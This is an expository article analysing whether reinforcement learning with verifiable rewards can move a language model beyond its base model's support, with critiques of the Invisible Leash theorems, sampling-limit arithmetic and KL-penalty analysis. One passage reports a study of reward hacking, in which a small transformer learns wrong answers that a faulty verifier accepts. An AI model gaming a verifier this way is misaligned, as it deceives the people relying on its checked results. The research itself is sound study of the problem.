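# Can reinforcement learning leave a base model's support? Whole-response and next-token versions of the claim

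## What it means for a response or a token to be in a model's support

Many papers on language models claim that reinforcement learning cannot make a model produce anything it could not already produce. In technical terms, the claim is that the trained model never leaves the *support* of the base model. The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. The *base model* is the model just before the reinforcement learning under study, even if it has already had other kinds of training.

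If a strong form of the claim that reinforcement learning cannot leave a base model's support holds, reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, and new abilities have to come from elsewhere, such as more pretraining text or imitating a stronger model. The claim became prominent when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled many responses per question before and after training and concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Other researchers have since offered formal proofs.

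The claim has several versions, some trivially true and some probably false, depending on what "support" and "could not produce" mean. A language model gives probabilities to single tokens and, through them, to whole responses, and "support" can refer to either. "Could not produce" can mean that the probability is exactly zero or that it is too small for anyone ever to see the response.

Most of the debate concerns one training method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models after pretraining. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores each response with a second neural network, the reward model. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. In each training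 step, the model samples some responses to a prompt, the program scores them, and the update makes the correct ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The claim is intuitively appealing because all the responses come from the model itself, so a response that is never sampled never earns a reward.

### From token probabilities to response probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it has a *prefix*, meaning the prompt x together with the part of the response already written, and it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

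q(v | prefix) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws the token that ends the response. The probability of a complete response y with T tokens then follows from the chain rule:

q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. This formula is exact, and Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) point out in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that it holds for any generative model.

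The softmax gives every token a positive probability after every prefix, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. A finite response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the base model's exact support contains every finite response, including correct proofs, wrong proofs and pages of random characters. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that pretraining also favors keeping a little probability on every token, because the loss on a token grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero.

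If support excludes only responses with a probability of exactly zero, the claim is trivially true, because the support contains every response and no training can take a model outside it. A program that picks tokens uniformly at random has the same support as the best language model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling over the vocabulary would also find a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of samples. For a particular solution of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance per attempt is about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰.

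Probabilities can become exactly zero when software samples from the model. Finite-precision arithmetic can round a tiny probability down to zero, and most evaluations also use some form of *truncated sampling*, which removes unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Under any such rule, the probability of a response is the product of its truncated token probabilities, as *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out, so a response has probability zero if truncation removes even one of its tokens.

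Sampling settings can rule out even fairly likely tokens. Yue and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, and *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used the same settings. A temperature of 0.6 raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales, which favours tokens that are already likely. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the temperature changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025. Because the first token now exceeds the 0.95 threshold alone, top-p discards the second. The sampler then can't produce a token that the model would pick one time in ten, or any response that uses that token at that point. A failure under these settings therefore reflects both the model and the sampling rule.

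### Exact and threshold support, at three levels

Since exact support excludes nothing, any version of the claim with content needs a cut-off. *Threshold support* is the set of outcomes with probability above some chosen small number. Both kinds of support apply at three levels:

- A token v, after a given prefix, is in exact support if q(v | prefix) > 0, and in threshold support if q(v | prefix) > δ.
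- A single response y is in exact support if q(y | x) > 0, and in threshold support if q(y | x) > ε.
- For the correct responses to a question taken together, what counts is the *correct mass* c, the sum of q(y | x) over every correct y. The question is within exact support if c > 0, and within threshold support if c > ε.

The threshold for tokens has its own symbol, δ, because reasonable thresholds for tokens and whole responses differ so much. A probability of 0.01 is rather low for a token but extraordinarily high for a whole response.

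Papers use the word "support" at all of these levels. The subtitle of *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) includes the phrase "candidate support", where the candidates are the possible next tokens at one position. In *MInTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) define an ε-support as the set of individual correct responses with probability above ε. Wu and colleagues use nearly the same formula but treat all reasoning traces that lead to the same verified answer as one item, so in practice their definition applies to the correct mass, the total probability of correct responses. Hewitt and colleagues turn the token-level threshold into a sampling rule that keeps every token with probability above, say, 0.0003.

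The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* describes two ways to treat text generation as a decision problem, which underlie the split between tokens and responses. The model can either take a single action, the whole response, given the prompt, or take a new action, the next token, given each prefix. If the model trains only on its own fresh samples, both descriptions lead to the same update, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. However, the two descriptions still differ on which actions the model could already take.

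### Likely tokens, unlikely responses

Support at the response level implies support at the token level. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, each at most 1, so it is no larger than the smallest of them. If q(y | x) > ε, then each token of y has probability above ε given x and the tokens before it. So a single token at or below ε puts the whole response outside the threshold support.

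The converse is false. If every token of a T-token response has probability above δ, the response is only guaranteed to have probability above δ^T, which shrinks exponentially with T.

Even if a model assigns probability 0.9 to each token in a 200-token response, the whole response has probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. That exact response would come up about once in 1.4 billion samples.

In the other case, nearly all tokens are certain, but the response includes five decisive steps, and the model takes the right option at each with probability 0.1. A few dozen continuations sampled at any one of these steps would very likely include the right option, but the model takes all five only about once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵).

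Measurements give some support to the pattern in the second case. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of reasoning from the model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.693 when two tokens are equally likely. About half of the positions had entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had entropy above 0.672. The uncertain positions often held words such as "suppose", "since" or "however", which open a new line of reasoning. Lowering the sampling temperature at only the uncertain positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the others, so the choices there seem to matter. High entropy alone does not show that a wrong choice prevents a correct answer, because several continuations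 may work equally well.

Chen and colleagues use the arithmetic of decisive steps in a theorem about their training method, in which a second model occasionally replaces a faulty passage with a short correction and the first model then continues. They assume that the first model gives the right next token a probability of at least ν after any prefix. Forcing the right token at N positions can then make a response at most (1/ν)^N times as probable as it was under the first model alone. With ν = 0.1 and N = 5, the factor is 100,000, which would raise the probability of the five-step response from one in 100,000 to near certainty. The floor ν is assumed to get a clean bound, and nobody has shown that real models satisfy it with a useful value. The theorem still shows how just a handful of tokens can keep a response far outside threshold support.

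### Why the correct mass usually matters more

Such tiny probabilities don't by themselves show that a response is unusual for the model, because ordinary responses are individually improbable too. Mudireddy and colleagues prove that, for long generated texts, the average negative log-probability per token is close to the average entropy of the next-token distributions. The probability of a typical long response therefore falls exponentially with its length.

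Figures from Wu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of a typical response's probability. On five mathematics benchmarks, the base model Qwen2.5-32B wrote an average of 1,426 tokens per response, with an average token entropy of 0.18. Multiplying the two gives a log-probability of about −257, or a probability somewhere around 10⁻¹¹⁰. The estimate is crude because it multiplies averages and ignores the sampling temperature, but no refinement would bring it anywhere near an observable frequency. The same model answered 43% of the questions correctly, with that success spread over an immense number of correct responses, almost none of which will ever be sampled twice.

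A probability threshold on single responses is close to useless for long ones. With any ε that a sampling experiment could detect, the base model's threshold support would be almost empty, and so would the trained model's. DAPO-32B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-32B, wrote 4,989 tokens per response at an average entropy of 0.29, and its typical responses are even rarer. The claim that training never lifts a response above ε would then be nearly true, but only because the responses are long.

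The correct mass avoids this problem and distinguishes the two cases above. Suppose the 10% alternatives at each of the 200 positions are mostly harmless, such as a synonym or a different order of terms. Then many neighbouring responses are also correct, and c may be close to 1 even though the exact wording has probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If instead every alternative makes the response wrong, c is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the case with five decisive steps, suppose only one option works at each step and no other route leads to the answer. Then the correct mass is 10⁻⁵, however many ways there are to phrase the text between those steps. A solution that chains several operations, each of which the model can perform alone, can be rare in this second way, and the token-level and response-level versions of the claim differ most for such solutions.

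If any correct response has probability above ε, the correct mass c is also above ε. But c can be large even when every correct response has probability far below ε, so a large c does not show that any particular solution had probability above ε.

### What repeated sampling can detect

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all correct responses directly. Researchers estimate the correct mass by sampling, and they usually report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − c)^k, and so

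pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. The measure comes from work on code generation, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. Putting the observed success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives values that are too low on average. The standard method avoids this bias by drawing n samples, with n at least k, counting the m correct ones, and computing the chance that k samples picked from the n without replacement include at least one of the m.

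The table applies the formula to four values of the correct mass, including the two from the worked cases.

| Correct mass c | pass@1 | pass@128 | pass@1,024 | pass@8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 12% | 64% | 99.97% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.001% | 0.13% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | under 0.00001% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.0006% |

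If a model's correct responses to a question have a total probability of one in a thousand, a few samples will probably all be wrong, but 8,192 samples will almost certainly include a correct one. If the total probability is 10⁻⁵, all 8,192 samples will be wrong more than nine times in ten.

Suppose a model produces no correct response in 8,192 samples. If its correct mass is c, the probability of this result is (1 − c)^8192, which equals 5% when c ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 2,700. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the correct mass is below 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, but 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴⁰ are both consistent with the result. When the number of samples k is large, the limit is close to 3/k. Wu and colleagues derive the same limit and use it to choose their threshold. With 1,024 samples the limit rises to about 0.3%, and with 128 to about 2.3%. The confidence level applies to each question separately,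 so among 100 questions with a correct mass exactly at the limit, about five would show no success.

The right threshold depends on the sampling budget, in training as well as in evaluation. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzle games and controlled how often the training data showed a useful action. Their reinforcement learning compared groups of attempts at the same puzzle, so a model could learn the action from a group only if at least one attempt used it and won. For a group of N attempts, the chance of this is pass@N, counting only wins that used the action as successes. A run had an even chance of learning the action when the base model's probabilities implied about 35 groups with such a success over the whole run. A standard run made 102,400 attempts, so a success with probability 10⁻⁵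 would be expected about once. When the training data showed the action in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 frequency did.

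## The support-preservation theorems in the Invisible Leash paper

The puzzle-game runs fit the intuition that a model can't learn from a success it never samples. Wu and colleagues tried to formalize that intuition in two theorems about complete responses, which appear in Appendix C of the February 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash*. Theorem C.1 covers responses with a probability of exactly zero under the base model, and Theorem C.3 covers responses with a probability below a small threshold ε. Theorem C.1 holds only for models quite unlike a real language model. Theorem C.3 puts a meaningful limit on single tokens, under strong assumptions, but no meaningful limit on long responses.

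### The induction in Theorem C.1

Theorem C.1 applies to *on-policy* training, in which every update uses responses freshly sampled from the current model. Under the theorem, if the base model gives a response y exactly zero probability (q(y | x) = 0), then π(y | x) = 0 after any number of updates, even if y is correct. In set notation, supp(π) ⊆ supp(q).

The proof goes by induction on the updates. Before the first update the trained model and the base model are identical, so the statement holds. Now suppose that it still holds after some number of updates, and let y\* be a correct response with π(y\* | x) = 0. The next update follows the gradient of the expected reward J:

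∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) × R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

R(x, y) is the reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The sum weights each response by its probability, so y\*, which has probability zero, contributes nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the update leaves the probability of y\* at zero, and repeating the argument for each update extends this conclusion to the whole training run.

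That conclusion does not follow. The sum shows only that y\* has no effect on the update. The update can still change the probability of y\*, because that probability depends on the parameters being updated. So the inductive step needs an extra assumption about how a model turns parameters into probabilities.

Corollary C.2 extends the theorem to pass@k. As k goes to infinity, the limit of the trained model's pass@k on a question cannot exceed the base model's. Because pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k, where c is the correct mass, this limit is 1 if c is above zero and 0 if c is zero. The corollary therefore rules out only the case where the base model has no chance of answering correctly and the trained model has some.

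The corollary compares only the limits of pass@k as k grows, so it doesn't restrict pass@k for any finite number of samples. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct response to a question from 10⁻⁵ to 0.5. Pass@1,024 then rises from about 1% to almost 100%, but the corollary still holds because the limits equal 1 for both models.

Theorem C.6, in the same appendix, makes the stronger claim that under "typical conditions" the trained model's pass@k limit is strictly lower than the base model's. With a softmax, this is impossible for any question that has a correct finite response, because both limits are 1. The limit stays at 1 even if training makes correct responses so unlikely that pass@k falls at every practical k.

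### A separate parameter for each response

Theorem C.1 is true of a model that is a table with one weight for each possible response. The probability of a response is its weight divided by the total. If an update multiplies the weights of correct samples by a number above 1 and the weights of wrong samples by a number below 1, a response with zero weight still has zero weight afterward, so its probability stays at zero even though the total may change.

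Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, state a related property for updates that multiply each response's probability by a factor depending only on its reward. Under such updates, any two responses with the same reward keep the same probability ratio throughout training. If one correct response starts out a million times rarer than another, it stays a million times rarer, and a response that starts at probability zero stays at zero.

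Even for a table, the result depends on normalizing the probabilities by dividing them by their sum. Suppose two responses have probabilities 1 and 0, and an update subtracts 0.1 from the first. A standard geometric projection would add the missing 0.1 back in equal shares, giving 0.95 and 0.05. The second response would then have a positive probability, although the model never sampled it.

No language model is a table of responses. Such a table would be impossibly large, and training it on one phrasing of a solution would not help with another phrasing, let alone with a new question.

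Softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, so real models never meet the premise q(y | x) = 0, and the theorem is only vacuously true of them. To apply it to real models, one has to read "zero" as "so small that the model never samples the response during training". The argument sounds just as convincing under this reading.

### Shared parameters break the inductive step

A toy model shows what goes wrong. It writes two tokens. The first is a with probability one in a million, and a′ otherwise. The second is b or c, and a single parameter w sets the probability of b after both prefixes:

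P(b | a) = P(b | a′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

At the start, w is about −4.6, so P(b) = 0.01. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for (a′, b). It might also accept (a, b), but this makes no difference because the model almost never writes a.

About one sample in a hundred is (a′, b). Each time, the update raises w, which makes b more likely. With a step size of 0.1, w reaches +4.6 after roughly 2,200 samples, and the chance that a has appeared even once among them is about 0.2%. P(b) is now 0.99 after a′, and it is also 0.99 after a, because the same parameter sets both. The probability of (a, b) has gone from 10⁻⁸ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 99 times its starting value. (The rewards also make a′ itself slightly more likely at the expense of a, but over the whole run this lowers P(a) by only about one part in ten thousand.)

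Training never sampled the response (a, b), so the response contributed nothing to any gradient, yet its probability rose 99-fold. It remains rare because its first token is rare and isn't trained in this example. If training also reinforces the other rare token choices in a response, the increases multiply.

The response in the previous section has five decisive steps, each with probability 0.1. Suppose each step also occurs alone in easier questions, which the model sometimes solves. If practice on those questions raises each step's probability to 0.9, and the gain carries over fully to the hard question, the probability of the five-step response rises from 10⁻⁵ to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, even if the model has never sampled it. Real models may not carry gains over this well, but Theorem C.1 does not rule it out.

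Li and colleagues give the general formula, which they credit to earlier work. For N equally weighted prompts and very small update steps, the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes at the rate

d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ_x′ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

The covariance is over responses y′ that the current model gives to prompt x′, and r is the reward. K is the *tangent kernel*, the inner product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′). It measures how much a parameter change that makes y′ more likely also makes y more likely. So y gains probability when the rewarded responses, to any prompt, tend to be those for which K is large. In the toy model, (a, b) and (a′, b) depend on w in the same way, so the kernel between them is positive from the start.

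If each prompt has its own parameters, the gradients for two different prompts have no coordinates in common, so their inner product is zero and only the prompt's own term is left. Li and colleagues state this as a corollary and use it to build a control for an experiment.

The experiment concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to give wrong answers that a faulty verifier accepts. A small transformer answered 64 multiplication questions with two-digit strings, so only 100 responses were possible and the researchers could compute the probability of each. For every question, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong string. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong string. The control model started from the same probabilities but had separate parameters for each question.

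At the start, wrong strings made up about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. In the transformer, this share fell to 2.5% on average when each wrong string was accepted on only one question, but ended at 16% when all 64 questions accepted the same one. Each question had exactly one accepted wrong string in both cases, so the difference had to come from the other questions. In the control, the share hardly depended on how many questions accepted the same string.

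The average was 16%, but the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, and whether hacking finished above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate. But the upward slope appeared in ten of eleven combinations of algorithm and learning rate, and training diverged in the eleventh. Most runs used exact expectations instead of sampled responses, but runs with sampling had the same slope. The experiment shows that training on some prompts changes the probabilities of responses to others. It does not test whether a response too rare to sample can become common, because with 100 possible answers, few responses are that rare.

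Sharing parameters across prompts can also make a correct response less likely. An appendix to *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) describes a model with two parameters and two equally likely prompts. Some parameter settings solve both prompts almost every time, but from a particular starting point, following the reward gradient raises the success probability to 1 on one prompt and drives it towards 0 on the other. Updates that help with the first prompt hurt the second, and once success on the second is rare, its gradient is too weak to reverse the decline.

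*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports something similar in trained language models. In two model families, RLVR on mathematics changed what the models could achieve on instruction-following prompts under repeated sampling, and RLVR on instruction following made correct mathematical answers harder to find by sampling. Much of the shift came from the first few tokens of the response, and experiments that controlled the opening confirmed that it affected success in mathematics. RLVR mostly reranked openings that were already available to the base model, but this affected whole responses on tasks outside the training.

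### Zeros that come from the sampler

Exact zeros do occur when software truncates the distribution before sampling, as with the top-p of 0.95 in Wu and colleagues' evaluations. Such a sampler often meets the premise of Theorem C.1. However, the zeros are not permanent, because the sampler recomputes which tokens to keep whenever the probabilities change.

In the earlier example, top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.6 discards a token with probability 0.1, leaving only the more likely token. If training raises the rare token's probability from 0.1 to 0.15, the probabilities after the temperature adjustment are about 0.947 and 0.053. The more likely token no longer reaches the 0.95 threshold on its own, so the sampler keeps both. The rare token's chance of being sampled therefore rises from exactly zero to about 5%.

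If training sampled without truncation, the model need not have discovered anything. It could have drawn the token one time in ten during training and earned rewards for it, with truncation excluding the token only during evaluation. Such an evaluation can therefore show a gain in exact support when the model has only become somewhat more likely to make a choice it already made regularly.

Theorem C.1 can still fail if training also uses the truncated sampler, so that the model never draws the token. Let top-p be 0.95 with no temperature adjustment, and let b have probability 0.2 after prefix a′ and 0.04 after prefix a, with one alternative token after each. The sampler keeps b after a′ but discards it after a, where the alternative has probability 0.96. Now let a shared parameter add equally to the score of b after both prefixes. Rewards for (a′, b) raise that parameter, and once it has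 added 2 to the score, b has probability 0.65 after a′ and 0.24 after a. The sampler now keeps b after both prefixes, so its probability for (a, b) has gone from exactly zero to positive without (a, b) ever being sampled.

b can return to the sampled set even without sharing between prefixes. If responses that use the 0.96 token after a turn are wrong because of something later in them, the updates lower that token's probability. Once it falls below 0.95, b can be sampled again. With top-k sampling, a token ranked k + 1 only needs to overtake the token ranked k.

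A token's probability stays at zero if the software bans the token regardless of its score. For example, a decoder that must produce valid code may block every token that would break the syntax. The conclusion of Theorem C.1 then holds, but for a different reason. The ban is outside the model, so no update to the model can lift it.

### From zero to a small ε

Theorem C.3 is the more ambitious result because it replaces zero probability with a threshold and so applies to softmax models. For a response with q(y | x) ≤ ε, it limits how fast the response's probability can grow. The appendix sets ε at the detection limit for 8,192 samples, about 3.66 × 10⁻⁴.

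The bound starts with one token after one prefix. It assumes that each prefix has its own adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary, and that the reward is between −1 and +1. Suppose the model samples token s and receives a reward of +1. The gradient of log π(s) is 1 − π(s) with respect to the score of s, and −π(v) with respect to the score of any other token v. These values all lie between −1 and +1, so an update with step size η changes each score by at most η. A reward of −1 flips the signs, so the same limit holds.

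If the update changes the score of each token v by d_v, the new probability of a token a is

π′(a) = π(a) × exp(d_a) / Σ_v π(v) exp(d_v)

The factor exp(d_a) is at most e^η. The denominator is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least e^(−η), so it is at least e^(−η) too. The probability of a therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(2η) in one update and e^(2ηK) in K updates. (The inequalities that Wu and colleagues cite would allow an exponent as large as 3ηK, but the bound with 2 is correct in this setting.)

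A response is a chain of T tokens, and each can grow by this factor, so the bound for the whole response is

π(y | x) ≤ e^(2ηTK) × q(y | x)

With η = 10⁻⁴ and K = 1,000 updates, the factor for a single token is e^0.2, or 1.22. This restricts the token meaningfully, since one with probability 0.01 can reach at most 0.0122. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the factor is e^200, or about 10⁸⁷. A bound of 10⁸⁷ times ε excludes nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

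The bound is weak because it loosens as responses get longer. Raising a probability from 3.66 × 10⁻⁴ to nearly 1 means multiplying it by about 2,700. With the same η and K, the bound allows that increase for any response of 40 tokens or more, and most mathematical solutions are far longer.

Wu and colleagues infer preservation from the bound because the trained probability is still a finite multiple of ε. That doesn't establish preservation, since every probability is a finite multiple of every positive ε; 0.99, for example, is about 2,700 times 3.66 × 10⁻⁴. For the response to stay negligible, the multiple would also have to be small.

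Limiting growth to a small multiple still would not preserve threshold support in the strict sense, because a response at 0.9ε needs to grow by only 11% to cross the threshold, and the bound permits that even for a single token. The argument does limit how fast a token's probability can grow. With η = 10⁻⁴, a token would need at least 23,000 updates to become 99 times as likely, but the bound allows it after that.

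The bound for responses is so loose partly because it lets every token's probability grow by 22%, even when that probability is already 0.99 and can barely grow. A tighter version would also cap each token's growth factor at 1/π(token). The response with five decisive steps at 0.1 and all other tokens certain could then grow by a factor of at most 1.22⁵, or 2.7, from 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. This would substantively limit how fast training can assemble known steps into a whole solution.

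Such a repair does not establish the general claim, for two reasons. First, real responses have many more than five uncertain positions. If a fifth of the tokens are uncertain, as Wang and colleagues measured, a 1,000-token response has 200 of them, and 1.22²⁰⁰ is still above 10¹⁷. Second, and more importantly, the whole derivation relies on separate scores for each prefix, the same kind of assumption that made Theorem C.1 true.

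In a transformer, the step size η multiplies changes to the weights, and every weight influences the scores after countless prefixes. Li and colleagues' kernel makes the difference visible. For separate scores, the kernel between a sampled token s and a token a after the same prefix is

K(a, s) = 1[a = s] − π(a) − π(s) + Σ_v π(v)²

where 1[a = s] is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. This expression never exceeds 2, which is another way to arrive at the 2 in the exponent. In a transformer the kernel is a sum over all the weights and has no such ceiling. Updates after other prefixes count as well, whereas with separate scores only updates at the same prefix matter. In the toy model, b became 99 times as likely after a without one update at that prefix.

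A model with separate scores for each prefix would also be nearly impossible to train. Long responses almost never repeat, so most prefixes beyond the first few tokens would occur at most once in training, and what the model learned at one prefix would not transfer to others. The per-token limit of 1.22 holds for such a model, but RLVR is useful only because real models generalize from the prefixes they were trained on.

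The derivation also has a smaller gap in how it treats rewards, because it assumes that each response gets a weight of at most 1. Some RLVR algorithms compare the responses in a group and divide each one's score by the group's standard deviation, which gives a single correct response among 16 a weight of about 3.9. The exponent grows in proportion, to nearly 8ηK.

### Which updates can raise an unsampled token

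The proof of Theorem C.3 treats only updates on wrong responses as able to raise the probability of a token the model did not sample, on the grounds that rewarding the sampled token lowers the probability of the others and penalizing it raises them. A reward does lower the score of every unsampled token, but it does not always lower the token's probability, which depends on how far its score moves relative to the others.

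Three tokens start with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and each has its own score. The table shows the result of a single update with a step size of 1, which is much larger than in practice so that the changes are easy to see.

| Update | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Reward the first | 0.913 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Penalize the first | 0.886 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
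| Reward the second | 0.674 | 0.238 | 0.088 |
| Penalize the second | 0.969 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

The third token's probability rises most when the model samples the second token and gets a reward for it. That update lowers each unsampled token's score in proportion to its probability, so the first token's score falls a lot and the third's hardly changes. If the second token is penalized instead, nearly all the freed probability goes to the first token, and the third loses more than half of its probability.

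For small steps, the kernel gives the exact condition under which an update raises the probability of an unsampled token a. Rewarding a sampled token s raises it when π(a) + π(s) is less than Σ_v π(v)², and penalizing s raises it when π(a) + π(s) is greater. A rare token therefore becomes more likely when the model is rewarded for another rare token or penalized for its most likely one.

The bound for single tokens holds despite the faulty premise, because the derivation above never used the sign of the reward. But the premise is misleading about the effects of training. Even in this three-token model, training on correct responses alone can broaden the model's choices, and training on wrong ones can fail to. Neither would be possible if only penalties could raise the probability of unsampled tokens.

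In practice, rewards and penalties both seem to favour the token that is already most likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* analyses them separately and finds that each tends to concentrate probability on that token. Rewards do so largely because the model samples it most often. After a penalty, the freed probability goes disproportionately to tokens that were already likely, as in the last row of the table.

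*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a matching trend for whole responses. On problems where the base model already gave correct solutions a high likelihood, RLVR raised it further. Where that likelihood started low, RLVR tended to lower it, and the model put more probability on its most likely answers, including wrong ones.

These findings support Wu and colleagues' pessimism about rare solutions better than their theorems do. Rare correct responses often do lose probability in current training. But this tendency depends on the data, the algorithm and what the model shares between problems, so it allows exceptions that a theorem would rule out.

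### What the October 2026 version changed

On 14 October 2026, Wu and colleagues posted a revised version of the paper without Theorem C.1 or Theorem C.3. It keeps the title and the leash metaphor, but the metaphor now describes an observation about "current RLVR practice", where they measured more questions losing a verified success than gaining one. They no longer present this as a consequence of how on-policy gradients work.

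The unit of analysis changed too. The February appendix calculates the threshold for a single correct response y\* that fails to appear in k samples. The October version applies the same calculation to the correct mass, which is the total probability that a response to the question passes verification. A question is accessible if its correct mass is above ε. This change makes the theory match the experiments, which had always counted a question as solved when any response passed. It also avoids the problem that nearly every individual long response is too rare to observe.

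Theorem C.1 put the trained model's support inside the base model's. The October version defines access per question, and its main formal statement gives an inclusion in the opposite direction. It considers an idealized update that multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1. Every question accessible to the base model stays accessible after the update, and others can become accessible when the total probability of their correct responses crosses ε. According to "The Invisible Leash", such reweighting can "expand practical access to solutions already present in the reference distribution's tail".

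The idealized update cannot cause any of the measured losses, so they must come from something that real training adds. Shared parameters and finite sampling are obvious candidates.

The October version of "The Invisible Leash" also withdraws a claim about entropy. Theorem C.6 in the February version held that any RLVR update lowers the entropy of the response distribution unless all responses earn the same reward. The proof relied on an equation relating the entropies of the base and trained models to the divergence between them, but that equation is not true in general. The October version gives a counterexample in which a base model assigns probability 0.9 to a wrong response and 0.1 to a correct one, and training brings both to 0.5. The correct response becomes five times as likely, while the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693. Training can therefore raise entropy when the model starts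 out mostly wrong, although it lowers entropy when the model already favours correct responses.

The October version also offers two hypotheses about the questions that the model solves only after training. The first is that a base model can often perform each operation a task needs, such as choosing a colour for one node of a graph, but seldom gets them all right in one response. Rewarding complete solutions would then make the operations succeed together more reliably. The second is that some base-model answers are right but in a format that the verifier rejects, and that training mainly fixes the format. The paper counts gains after adjusting its answer checking to accept more formats, which reduces the second effect but doesn't rule it out. It doesn't include the controlled comparisons that would separate the two.

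## What a KL penalty allows, per response and per token

Another argument that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its base model considers the training objective rather than individual updates. Many reinforcement learning recipes subtract a KL penalty from the reward when the model drifts from the base model. When rewards are 0 or 1, a short formula gives how often the model that scores best under this penalized reward would answer correctly. The penalty limits how much more likely a rare correct response can become, but a weak penalty restricts almost nothing.

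The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π ‖ q) = Σ_y π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / q(y | x) )

For each response, the log measures how much more probable it has become, and the sum averages this over the trained model's own responses. The divergence is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. For a single question, training then maximizes

J(π) = E_π[R(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ q)

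where E_π is the average over responses from π. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving away. At λ = 0.1, a divergence of 10 costs as much as a correct answer earns. (Many papers write β for λ, but Wu and colleagues use β for 1/λ.)

### The best policy and its correct mass

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action, so q and π are both policies. To find the best one, define

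π\*(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y q(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/λ)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the definition for the reward gives R = λ log(π\*/q) + λ log Z, and putting this into the objective gives

J(π) = λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by λ times its divergence from π\*.

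With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, exp(R/λ) is e^(1/λ) or 1. If the base model's correct mass is c, then Z = 1 − c + e^(1/λ)c, and the correct mass of the best policy is

c\* = e^(1/λ)c / (1 − c + e^(1/λ)c)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. The best policy multiplies the base model's odds by e^(1/λ), whatever they were.

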